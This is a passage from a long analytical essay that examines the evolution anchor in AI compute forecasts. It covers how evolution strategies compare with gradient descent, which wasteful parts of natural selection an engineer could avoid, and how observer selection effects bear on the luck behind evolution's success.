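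Many evolutionary searches use even less information, because they respond only to which candidates did better. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) credits Teytaud and co-authors with general limits on how fast such searches can converge. A simple version of these limits comes from counting the possible rankings. Thirty candidates can be ranked in 30! ways, so a ranking provides at most log2(30!), or about 108 bits. Halving the distance to the best setting in each of a million dimensions takes a million bits. A search that ranks 30 candidates per round therefore needs at least about 9,300 rounds, or 280,000 evaluations, for each halving. On the bowl above, an evolution strategy that uses the scores themselves would need about 2.8 million, while gradient descent could reach the bottom in one step.

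The same counting works for animals. If half of a population of N animals breeds, knowing which half provides just under N bits of information. This matches Hledík and colleagues' limit for an asexual species in which only half the population breeds.

### Small populations and billions of parameters

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies could do about as well as reinforcement learning on games and control tasks, although they needed more experience. (Some later papers give the team's largest population as 1,440, and others as 10,000.) The same year, Zhang, Clune and Stanley used evolution strategies to match gradient descent update for update on a network with about three million parameters, with populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands. These results suggested that a language model with billions of parameters would need an impossibly large population.

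In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies with a population of 30 to fine-tune language models, which means training existing models further on a particular task. The models learned Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 31% to 67%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55%. Across seven models, the average gain was 36 percentage points for evolution strategies and 18 to 21 for reinforcement learning, with the same number of training evaluations. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of those evaluations to match the final result of reinforcement learning.

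However, reinforcement learning also gets only one score for each whole answer. Qiu and colleagues did not compare their method with training on worked solutions, which gives feedback on every token. Their results suggest an exchange rate of about one or lower, but this is against the weakest kind of gradient.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) investigated why so few variants are enough. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles using 500 updates of 30 variants each, or 15,000 variants in total, but by the worst-case calculation, matching a single gradient step would take 14 billion evaluations.

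For most of the run, every variant scored worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. A random change to billions of parameters usually makes a model somewhat worse, by a similar amount in every direction. Variants whose changes happen to point partly in a helpful direction lose less, so comparing their scores still shows which direction improves the model. Averaging the changes then cancels much of the random part. When Dailey and colleagues instead followed only the best of the 30 variants, scaled down to the usual step size, the model improved less.

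Their model of the process gives the expected gain from one update as approximately:

gain along the gradient − (step size² × total curvature) ÷ (2 × population)

Total curvature is the sum, over all directions, of how sharply the score falls away. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the penalty, because moving in a flat direction doesn't lower the score. If the million-parameter bowl curves in only 1,000 directions and is flat in the rest, the 1,000,001 in the progress formula becomes 1,001, and 30 random directions achieve 3% of the progress of a gradient step. If the bowl curves in only 30 directions, 30 random directions achieve about half.

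The measurements fit this account. The gain per update stopped rising at a population of about 30, although larger populations continued to reduce the random part of each update. At that size, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit towards improvement.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this drift accumulates and can make training unstable, and recommends searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to reduce the loss. Dailey and colleagues found little harm over 500 updates, but that doesn't show what would happen over a much longer search.

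Small populations also fail if the variants all get the same score. With right-or-wrong rewards, the two variants in a pair often tie, and a tie gives no direction. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the smallest number of pairs that has a 95% chance of including at least one that differs:

pairs needed = log(0.05) ÷ log(share of pairs that tie)

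The answer is 29 if 90% of pairs tie, 299 if 99% tie, and about 30,000 if 99.99% tie. If the model never succeeds, every pair ties and no population is large enough.

### Searching from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained on a large amount of text, which makes the search much easier. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made random changes to pretrained models and measured how many of the changes improved performance. The share rose steadily with model size. For one model with 7 billion parameters, they tested 5,000 randomly changed copies, kept the best and combined their answers by vote. This did about as well as reinforcement learning or evolution strategies with the same amount of computation, although some of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

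Good solutions, by contrast, are rare around an untrained network, and Gan and Isola compare finding one to finding a needle in a haystack. They reproduced the difference with small networks that predict the next value of a curve. When a network had been pretrained on several kinds of curve, some of 1,000 random changes to its weights made it predict a straight line well. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect on the network's output, and good solutions were far from the starting weights. Success at fine-tuning therefore shows that a search using only scores can adjust an ability the network nearly has, but not that such a search could have produced the ability.

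The best evidence on training from scratch comes from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025). Its method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a matrix from two much thinner matrices, which lets a graphics processor score many variants at once. For the million-parameter matrix above, Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that building the changes this way adds only 0.4% to the squared error.

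Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with populations of 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network of a different design trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data. The run with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation run. A population of two did much worse than the large ones.

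GPU-hours probably understate the difference in computation, because the evolved model used simple integer arithmetic and ran efficiently in parallel. Each update of the comparison network used 16 sequences of text. If each of the million variants read one sequence of similar length, and a gradient takes three times the computation of an evaluation, then each update of the evolved model took about 22,000 times as much computation. The comparison network had roughly 5 million parameters, so the worst-case penalty would have been about 3 million. Even when training from scratch, the penalty was therefore well below the worst case, at least for a small model scored every 100 characters.

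A tiny network can do well from a random start with very few variants. Dailey and colleagues trained one with 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using a population of 16 variants.

The table below shows what Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP would become if gradient descent could replace natural selection at each of these rates. The worst case treats the 2.5 × 10^8 constrained letters of the human genome as the parameters.

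| Source of the exchange rate | Computation saved by using gradients | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, against reinforcement learning | None | 10^41 |
| From scratch, in GPU-hours | 180 times | 6 × 10^38 |
| From scratch, in text processed | 22,000 times | 5 × 10^36 |
| Worst case | 1.7 × 10^8 times | 6 × 10^32 |

These conversions assume that an animal's life is as informative as one evaluation of a network, and that gradient descent would have to make the same improvements that natural selection made. Neither assumption is likely to be true. But the range of more than eight orders of magnitude shows that the exchange rate affects the result more than any correction to the number of nematodes.

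### How natural selection differs from these algorithms

An evolution strategy has a central model. A program collects the variants' scores, averages their changes, updates the central model and discards the variants. Natural selection has no way to keep an unchanged parent while its altered copies are tested, because the offspring themselves are the next generation. If every offspring were worse than its parent, as in Dailey and colleagues' experiments, an asexual species would decline.

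Sexual reproduction does some of the work of the central average. When parents' genes mix, the share of the population carrying each variant changes according to how its carriers did compared with everyone else:

change in a variant's share = covariance between carrying it and relative number of offspring

This has the same form as the evolution strategies update, with gene frequencies as the parameters. A sexual species can therefore adjust thousands of gene variants in one generation without explicitly calculating an average. An asexual species is closer to the version that followed only the best of 30 variants.

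Evolution strategies alter every parameter of every variant, while a human child has only a few dozen new mutations among billions of DNA letters. Selection in a sexual species therefore works mostly on differences already present in the population, and it can run short of them.

A training run also uses all its evaluations to optimise for one target, whereas natural selection divides its evaluations among millions of species in different niches, and a better gill in one species doesn't help another. The traits favoured within a niche also change over time. If dry years favour large beaks and wet years favour small ones, a bird population can undergo strong selection for decades and end up with the same beak size it started with. Both effects make natural selection less efficient at producing a particular ability than an evolution strategy with the same number of evaluations.

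The results of an evolutionary algorithm depend heavily on how well people design it. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* reports that these algorithms generally work well only after a great deal of adjustment, and only on problems with suitable properties. Nobody adjusted natural selection, but its mutation rates, sexes and patterns of development also evolved, and they may suit its problems better than a programmer's first attempt would. A poor result from an evolutionary algorithm is therefore weak evidence that natural selection performed equally badly.

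### When a language model proposes the changes

The searches described so far make their changes blindly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, instead uses language models to propose edits to a computer program. An automatic test scores each edited program, and the best ones become starting points for more edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. It needed thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used weaker models, typically needed millions.

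An invented example shows how much compute good proposals can save. Suppose improving a program requires one particular string of ten characters, and there are 100 possible characters. Random typing would need about 10^20 attempts, or 10^26 FLOP at 10^6 FLOP per test. Now suppose a language model that understands the program suggests the right edit once in 1,000 attempts. If it has 10^12 parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per attempt, the 1,000 attempts take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 50 million times less than random typing.

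Finding the edit takes 66 bits of optimisation. Testing 1,000 proposals and keeping the one that works provides 10 bits, so counting trials would miss the other 56, which come from the model's knowledge of what programs look like.

Acquiring that knowledge also took computation. At the sizes Ord assumes for GPT-4, pretraining would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half of what random typing needed, so the model would save less than half of the computation on a single problem. The large saving comes from using the same pretraining for many problems, which blind mutation can't do. Human engineers have the same advantage, since they apply what they learned from earlier designs to each new one.

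### Comparing what the two searches produced

Another approach is to skip the search processes and compare their products. Paul Christiano did this for several problems that both evolution and engineers have solved. He judged that human artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their natural counterparts for the same performance, and that manufacturing adds a further gap of two to four orders of magnitude. His individual comparisons, which use technology from before about 2019, vary more:

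| Artefact | Measure | Orders of magnitude worse than nature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 |
| Light sensor | Overall performance for its power | 3 to 4 |
| Graphics processor | Computation per watt | 1 to 2 |
| Graphics processor | Energy to manufacture | 4 |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
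| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 4 |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 2 |

Many of these are rough guesses. For energy storage, Christiano's inputs are 20,000 hours for a gas plant and 12 hours for a liver, a gap of three orders of magnitude, not two. The sample also favours problems that engineers can solve. He noted that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless, so few people try to build one.

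If the pattern extends to intelligence, a machine that matches the brain might need 10 to 1,000 times as much computation to run. Cotra's central assumption was 10 times. But the comparison doesn't tell us how to convert evolution's search into training computation, because it measures how good the designs are, not how much search it took to find them. It does suggest that one trial by an engineer achieves as much as a very large number of trials by natural selection, since solar panels took decades to develop and photosynthesis has had billions of years.

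### Could one number describe both searches?

Extending the pattern to intelligence assumes that the gap between natural and human designs is roughly the same in every field. In a December 2025 discussion of Cotra's report, a commenter who had called this "a crazy argument" explained what could justify it. Someone defending the argument would have to specify which measures it covers, collect more and better data, and check whether the gap was also constant across fields in years such as 1950 or 2000. They would also need a reason to compare the size of a brain with the size of a network, instead of comparing the computation used to train each.

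The commenter also sketched a theory that would predict a constant gap. If two searches are both far from the best possible design, perhaps how well each does in any sufficiently large and complicated field depends mostly on a single number, its optimisation power. The difference between the two numbers would then produce a similar gap in all such fields.

The problem with this theory is that the same number of extra bits can produce very different gaps in performance. Suppose one search picks the best of 1,000 random designs and another picks the best of a million, which amounts to about 10 and 20 bits of optimisation. If quality follows a normal distribution, the winners are on average 3.2 and 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the second is about 1.5 times as far above it as the first. If instead designs become half as common each time performance doubles, the second winner performs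 about 1,000 times as well as the first. A constant gap therefore requires good designs to become rarer at a similar rate in every field.

Christiano's figures also conflict with using a single number for search strength. Solar panels are more efficient than plants but take far longer to produce as much energy as was used to make them, and one number can't put engineers both ahead of natural selection and behind it. A defender of the theory could exclude measures that weren't under selection pressure, since a leaf has to make back its energy quickly and a panel doesn't. But choosing the measures after seeing the gaps can make almost any pattern appear. Among the six comparisons of energy use, efficiency or performance, the average gap is 1.8 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so a prediction for a new field would typically be wrong by a factor of about 40.

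Human technologies also improve at different rates. Living things barely change over a few decades, so the gap between technology and nature could stay the same across fields only if technology improved equally fast in all of them. Christiano estimated that computation per watt improves tenfold about every five years, while the price of solar panels had fallen only about a hundredfold since the 1960s. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane moved 0.02 to 0.06 kilogram-metres per joule. Their Model B, seven years later, moved 0.036 to 0.12, slightly less than double.

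These measures aren't strictly comparable, and more data could reveal a clearer pattern. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists about 30 problems to examine, from jumping to recording sound, but has no results yet. For now, the artefacts support a loose expectation that engineers' designs will be somewhat less energy-efficient than nature's, but they don't provide a law for converting the amount of search evolution did into the amount engineers would need.

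### Hobbhahn's case for a lower weight

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn reduced the weight of the evolution anchor from Cotra's 10% to 3% in his best-guess version of her model. He argued that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that engineers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into AI systems. He used 5% in a separate estimate that allowed for considerations outside the model, but advised readers not to take these weights too literally.

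Ahuja and Schmidt list his criticism as one that lowers the anchor by an unknown amount. The anchor assumes that the two kinds of search are about equally efficient. If gradient descent is thousands of times better, reducing the anchor's weight is more consistent than dividing 10^41 by an exchange rate and keeping the weight at 10%. 10^41 can still serve as an upper bound, though a much looser one.

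His point about human knowledge has held up well. Pretraining on human-written text makes random changes to a large model useful, and it also lets a language model propose good edits to a program.

The efficiency argument is strongest when gradient descent gets detailed feedback, as in predicting text. If training needs the long horizons that Cotra considered, gradient descent, like evolution, would have to work from occasional scores. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that in that case its advantage over evolution strategies could be small or absent. Anyone who expects transformative AI to need such training has less reason to cut the weight to 3%.

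## How much of evolution's search was aimed at intelligence

Engineers could also save computation by aiming their search more directly at intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, so most of it acted on immune systems, digestion, mating and other things an AI doesn't need. This is a reason to lower Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. There are also reasons to raise it, because evolution searched among brain designs that nobody knows how to describe, and it may have become better at searching over time.

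### Waste an engineer could avoid

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution's search was wasteful. Much selection went into races between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Even when two mutations have similar effects, selection has to test each one separately. A species can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would try larger changes or set tests that get harder more gradually.

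Even when intelligence helps an animal, its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Greater intelligence can require more energy and a longer childhood, and where most animals die young, few live long enough to use what they learn. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with tests that take far less computation than simulating a brain for a whole lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an artificial environment that favours abstract reasoning over fast reactions or sharp eyesight.

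They also point out that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. Evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all selection. However, this saving can't be subtracted from Cotra's figure, because her count begins with the first neurons, which evolved long after cells had an energy supply.

Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far too large for an efficient search, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could support. She also expects artificial tests to be much less noisy than survival in the wild. These two savings largely overlap, because a search with a smaller population would miss small improvements unless its test were also less noisy. In the simplest model of genetic drift, the effective population size is the number of animals divided by the variance in offspring number due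 to luck. If a less noisy test cuts that variance a hundredfold, a search with 10,000 simulated animals can detect the same small advantages as one with a million could before.

### Turning the list into a number

It is tempting to say that if 1% of selection was for intelligence, an engineer needs 1% of the computation. A simple model gives a smaller saving. Suppose fitness is the sum of 100 independent traits, all equally variable and equally important, and intelligence is one of them. Then, in each generation:

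progress in one trait = progress if selection acted on that trait alone ÷ √(number of traits)

If selection is spread evenly over 100 traits, intelligence receives 1% of the bits. The bits needed for a small shift in a trait grow with the square of the shift, so intelligence advances a tenth as fast as it would under selection for intelligence alone. Dropping the other 99 traits therefore reduces the number of generations needed by a factor of 10, not 100.

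The table combines this with guesses for other kinds of waste.

| Waste | Assumption | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection on other traits | 100 equally important traits | 10 |
| Luck | Cleaner tests allow a population 100 times smaller | 100 |
| Long evaluations | An hour's test replaces a worm's four-day generation | 100 |
| Hopeless mutations | Engineers can reject half of all candidates untested | 2 |
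| Stalled progress | Greater intelligence paid off a tenth of the time | 10 |
| **Product** | | **2 × 10^6** |

Dividing 10^41 by 2 × 10^6 gives 5 × 10^34 FLOP. The five assumptions behind this discount are not extreme, but there is little evidence for any of them. Someone slightly more optimistic who raises each saving tenfold gets a discount of 2 × 10^11 and a total of 5 × 10^29 FLOP. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about 2.2 orders of magnitude either way. But someone who is too optimistic about one factor is likely to be too optimistic about the others, in which case the error approaches five orders of magnitude.

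Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and found no basis for choosing between these figures. Spread over five factors, they mean that each factor reduces the computation by an average of 10, 100 or 100,000 times. Whether their brute-force argument worked depended on which figure was right, because the fastest supercomputer at the time was 15 to 28 orders of magnitude too slow to re-run evolution in one year, and more efficient search would have to close that gap.

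Their largest discount can't apply to Cotra's total. It would leave 10^16 FLOP, enough to run one human-sized brain for ten seconds, and a search must use at least as much computation as testing the candidate it ends up with. A discount can also overlap with corrections made elsewhere. Gradient descent already exploits similarities between changes and avoids many hopeless ones, so a forecaster who has divided 10^41 by an exchange rate for gradients shouldn't discount for those advantages again.

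### A space of designs that nobody can specify

All these savings assume that an engineer can set up a search that includes an intelligent design among its possibilities. Jennifer Lin doubts this, and Ahuja and Schmidt quote her view that evolution's space of brain designs seems much larger than the space of 2020 algorithms, "in a way that we don't even know ...". Signals in the brain run backwards as well as forwards through a complicated network, and some theories of intelligence treat that interplay as central. The rule for how a brain's state changes from moment to moment also seems more complicated than in artificial networks. The brain's structure can also change during life, whereas engineers usually fix a network's structure before training.

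An engineer who defines the search space too narrowly may exclude every design that works, but too broad a space may make the search hopeless. A commenter under *A review of the bio anchors report* called the missing ingredient a "special sauce". In the commenter's rough summary, Lin seemed to see about a 50% chance that the brain has such an ingredient and that an imitation of evolution would miss it, and Cotra about a 10% chance. The commenter thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted this description and replied that the amount of special sauce is a free parameter that could dominate the whole debate. She said she would like to see more work on estimating it.

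In principle, simulating chemistry would avoid the need to specify the space. Simulated genomes would build bodies by the same physical laws as real ones, so every design that evolution could reach would be available. But by the earlier estimate, tracking atoms would take at least 10^75 FLOP, so this is not a practical answer to Lin.

She proposes estimating the size of a space that includes the brains evolution produced, then calculating what various search algorithms would need to find a human brain or another general intelligence in it. She suggests that a brute-force search, which tries every combination, could give an upper bound.

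The bound would be extremely loose. Testing one brain-sized design for 32 years takes 10^24 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP pays for 10^17 tests. That is enough to try every combination of only 56 yes-or-no choices. If a brain design contains 10^7 bits, Worden's rough limit, there are 2^(10^7) combinations, a number with about three million digits. But if the effect of each choice didn't depend on the others, and one test of each option were enough, an engineer could settle them one at a time:

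10^7 choices × 2 tests × 10^24 FLOP = 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Searching the same space could therefore take either 2 × 10^31 FLOP or more than any physical computer could perform. The amount depends much less on the size of the space than on whether partial improvements raise the score, as in the coin example. An estimate like Lin's would need to establish both.

Nobody has made one, because that would first require writing down the choices. Lin notes that research on neural architecture search, the automated design of networks, has not thoroughly explored connection patterns as complicated as the brain's. Ahuja and Schmidt thought her criticism supported a higher estimate but lacked the expertise to quantify it.

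Her argument is better expressed as a probability that a re-run fails than as a multiplier on 10^41, since more computation doesn't help a search that excludes the answer. Models trained by gradient descent can now do tasks that take people hours, so an essential ingredient is less likely to be missing than it seemed when she wrote in 2022. A missing ingredient could still matter for abilities those models lack.

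### How evolution may have improved its own search

A genome encodes a process of development, not a list of body parts, and mutations alter that process. Because the same genes help to build both legs, one mutation can lengthen both. If each leg had separate instructions, lengthening both would take two matching mutations, and the first alone would make the animal limp. Biologists call this capacity to produce useful variation evolvability.

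Selection can't favour a way of developing because it will be useful later. In a 2015 essay on how evolution can learn, the evolutionary theorists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry drew a comparison with learning systems, which also have no access to future cases but do well on new ones that share regularities with old ones. In the same way, a process of development that reflects the regularities of past environments could work well in new environments that share them.

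In *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), Watson and other colleagues set out a broader version, in which new abilities come more from changed relationships between parts than from better parts. They argue that selection on how an organism's traits vary together is equivalent to reinforcement learning, and that relationships between species can also come to store information about the past. In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues extend the mathematics of neural networks to all of evolution, including the origin of life. An equivalence between evolution and learning doesn't show how much faster the search became.

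*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in simulations. The organisms were insect-like patterns with four body parts, such as wings or antennae. Each part had four on-or-off traits, giving 65,536 (2^16) possible bodies, though the paper gives 2^12 in some places. Each organism developed from embryo to adult through a network of genes that switched one another on and off. A mutant replaced its parent only if its adult form was fitter in the current environment.

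Each environment favoured one target body. Kouvaris and colleagues chose eight targets built from the same parts in different combinations, but selected for only three of them, switching between the three at regular intervals. They then grew 5,000 random embryos with the evolved network and checked whether the adults included the five targets that selection had never favoured.

When the target switched every two generations, the network produced a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When the target switched every four million generations, the network produced only the first one. At 40,000 generations, it produced all three, and occasionally three of the unseen ones as well. It did not produce all eight at any interval.

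The reason was overfitting, in which a learner memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. The match to unseen targets improved at first, then deteriorated while the match to the three familiar ones kept improving. Machine learning has standard remedies for this, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried biological versions of them at a switching interval of 20,000 generations:

| Condition | Result |
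| --- | --- |
| Random noise in the target | Unseen bodies more common, but overfitting only delayed |
| Fitness cost for strong connections between genes | Similar improvement, which lasted |
| Fitness cost that favours fewer connections | All eight targets |

The penalty that favoured fewer connections worked across a range of strengths, but when it was too strong the network learned nothing. In a final test, Kouvaris and colleagues fixed the gene network and let only the embryo evolve, for up to 2,500 generations. Organisms from all three conditions reached new targets faster than those evolved without noise or penalties, and the ones with few connections improved most.

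Their measure of variety fell from 16 bits to 4 in the successful condition, because each of the four parts now took one of two useful forms. A random embryo therefore had a one in 16 chance of developing into any particular target, compared with one in 65,536 at the start. Development thus supplied 12 bits of the search. With ten parts of the same kind, it would supply 30 bits and make each target about a billion times more likely.

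An earlier version of the paper, *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015), warns that ruling out bad variants has a negligible effect when the space of possibilities is enormous. Ruling out 99% of the bad variants makes a good one only 100 times more likely. The large gains come from finding the few dimensions along which useful bodies differ. The simulation had such dimensions because Kouvaris and colleagues put them there, so it doesn't show how regular real environments are.

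If development did improve in this way, later trials were worth more than earlier ones, and a count that treats all trials alike misses the difference. A complete re-run would still need no upward adjustment, because its count includes the trials that improved development. An engineer who skips those trials and uses a poor encoding would need more trials than evolution did. A similar problem arises because Cotra's count starts at the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of the genome was itself a valuable product of evolution, and much of it is older than neurons. For a re-run that starts at the first neurons without that organisation, 10^41 could be too low.

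### Can engineers copy the compact genome?

Cotra's genome anchor assumes engineers could encode rules for wiring a network, as the genome does for a brain, instead of encoding every connection. But she doubted they could design such an encoding quickly. Current networks perform about 1 to 100 operations per parameter at each step, while a genome-like design would perform millions. Researchers would have to work out how genes direct brain development, or invent something as effective. She also saw little evidence that gradient descent could search such a space efficiently.

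Alexei Koulakov, Anthony Zador and colleagues studied this "genomic bottleneck" in artificial networks. They trained a small network, representing the genome, to generate the connection strengths of a larger one. Their method compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones without further training. On harder problems, the compressed description also helped with new tasks.

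These results show that some trained networks have short descriptions. But the researchers used gradient descent to find them, and the tasks were much simpler than those a brain performs. The experiments make a compact encoding of intelligence more plausible, but they don't show how much computation it would take to find one.

### Pressures that may have been needed anyway

The discount assumes that selection for other traits contributed nothing to intelligence. The simulated insects are a small-scale counterexample. The penalty on connections had nothing to do with matching the target body, so an engineer cutting out misdirected selection would probably have removed it. Without the penalty, the gene network never evolved the ability to produce all eight targets.

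Changes can also matter long before they bring any visible benefit. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a simple model in which selection favours longer-lived patterns. Many of the mutations it accepts seem to achieve nothing, but they allow single changes to build up into larger ones that eventually produce longer-lived patterns. In experiments that bred pictures on a computer, steering directly towards a chosen picture was very difficult because the necessary intermediate pictures didn't look like it. A search that rewarded only intelligence could fail for the same reason if the early stages of a brain don't look intelligent.

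An engineer could probably do without some of the other selection pressures. Better immune systems may have helped intelligence to evolve by letting animals live long enough to benefit from learning, but a programmer can choose how long a simulated animal lives. Selection for seeing, moving or predicting what other animals will do is harder to dismiss, because the circuits that evolved for these may have become parts of more general abilities. An AI might gain some of what those circuits provided by learning from human text, but then the engineer would no longer be repeating evolution's search.

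Even a few such stepping stones reduce the discount. In the example with 100 traits, selecting for intelligence alone saved a factor of 10. If nine of the other traits were necessary for intelligence, the engineer would have to select on ten, and the saving would fall to a factor of √(100 ÷ 10), or about 3. Biologists can estimate how strongly selection acts on a trait today, but they can't tell from that whether intelligence could have evolved without the trait.

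## Correcting for luck in evolution's success

All the totals so far come from Earth, where evolution did produce human-level intelligence. Anyone estimating such a total must live on a planet where this happened, even if it rarely does. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. If intelligence evolves on only one in a thousand planets like the early Earth, 10^41 FLOP is what a lucky run used. An engineer who repeated the run would probably get worms, insects and fish, but not human-level intelligence.

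In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, which also contains his energy estimate, Erdil suggested dividing evolution's total computation by the probability that this much is enough. If that probability is one in a thousand, 10^41 becomes 10^44. But we can't see the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence, so the probability could be far smaller, perhaps so small that the evolution anchor sets no useful limit.

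### What our own existence shows

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Whether our existence favours the first depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, defines the two main answers:

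- The self-sampling assumption: reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, such as all intelligent beings.
- The self-indication assumption: reason as if you were a random pick from all possible observers. This favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world are, so seeing the number moves the odds to 100 to 1 for heads. Under the self-indication assumption, you start at 100 to 1 for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the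 number then brings the odds back to even.

The same method works for planets. We can start with even odds between an easy hypothesis, that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10, and a hard one, that it evolves on one in 10^1000. Under the self-sampling assumption, the odds stay even, because every observer in either case finds that intelligence evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds become 10^999 to 1 for the easy hypothesis, because it implies that many times more observers like us. Even if other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be favoured by 10^975 to 1.

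The self-indication assumption favours intelligence being easy to evolve, but only up to a point. If intelligence usually appeared early, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years to evolve on their planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the assumption allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though not so rare that most of the universe's resources go unused. The assumption therefore limits the correction for luck but doesn't remove it.

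However, the assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists, which many people find unacceptable. Those who reject the assumption for this reason have to look at the details of evolution on Earth.

### Intelligence in other lineages

The selection effect guarantees only that the traits observers need evolved at least once, in the observers' own ancestors. The presence of any other trait is ordinary evidence about how often that trait evolves. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers and that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. A trait that observers do need provides the same kind of evidence if it also evolved a second time, independently.

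Complex brains have several such origins. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. Our line split from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food without training. Our line split from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom also mention dolphins but give no date.

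To see how strong this evidence could be, suppose a second lineage has a 50% chance of evolving a complex brain if doing so is easy, and a one in a million chance if it is hard. If that lineage did evolve one, the odds that it is easy would rise by a factor of 500,000. A third lineage with a complex brain would raise them by the same factor again, but only if the two cases were independent.

These cases may not be independent. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The ancestor may also have passed on less visible advantages. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many groups, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. A single lucky event could also have helped several lineages. Some older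 fossil data suggest that brains barely grew relative to bodies throughout the age of the dinosaurs and then began to grow after the extinction that ended it. If that extinction was the lucky event, elephants and crows benefited from it as much as we did, though it is harder to see how it would have helped octopuses.

An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't easily become a general one. No other living species has reached that level, but this is only weak evidence that reaching it is hard, since the first species to do so may prevent others from following. The separate origins of intelligence are therefore strongest as evidence that evolution didn't need extreme luck to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a crow's. They are much weaker evidence about the origin of neurons or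 the final steps to human intelligence.

### Steps that usually take too long

The timing of evolution provides evidence about those gaps. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken a large part of the Sun's lifetime to appear. Stars and species change for unrelated reasons, so he expected the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be either far shorter than a star's life or far longer. If it were shorter, we would probably find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that the typical time is far longer, and that we live on one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

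His model attributes the delay to a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step hard if it is against the odds within the time allowed. If N such steps must happen in order, and each has a constant small chance per year, then:

chance of completing all N in time T ≈ (T/w1 × T/w2 × … × T/wN) ÷ N!

Here w1 to wN are the average waits for each step, and N! (N factorial) accounts for the steps having to happen in order. With three steps that each take on average 100 times longer than the planet stays habitable, about one planet in six million succeeds. The chance grows as T^N, so doubling the time makes success eight times as likely with three steps and about 1,000 times as likely with ten.

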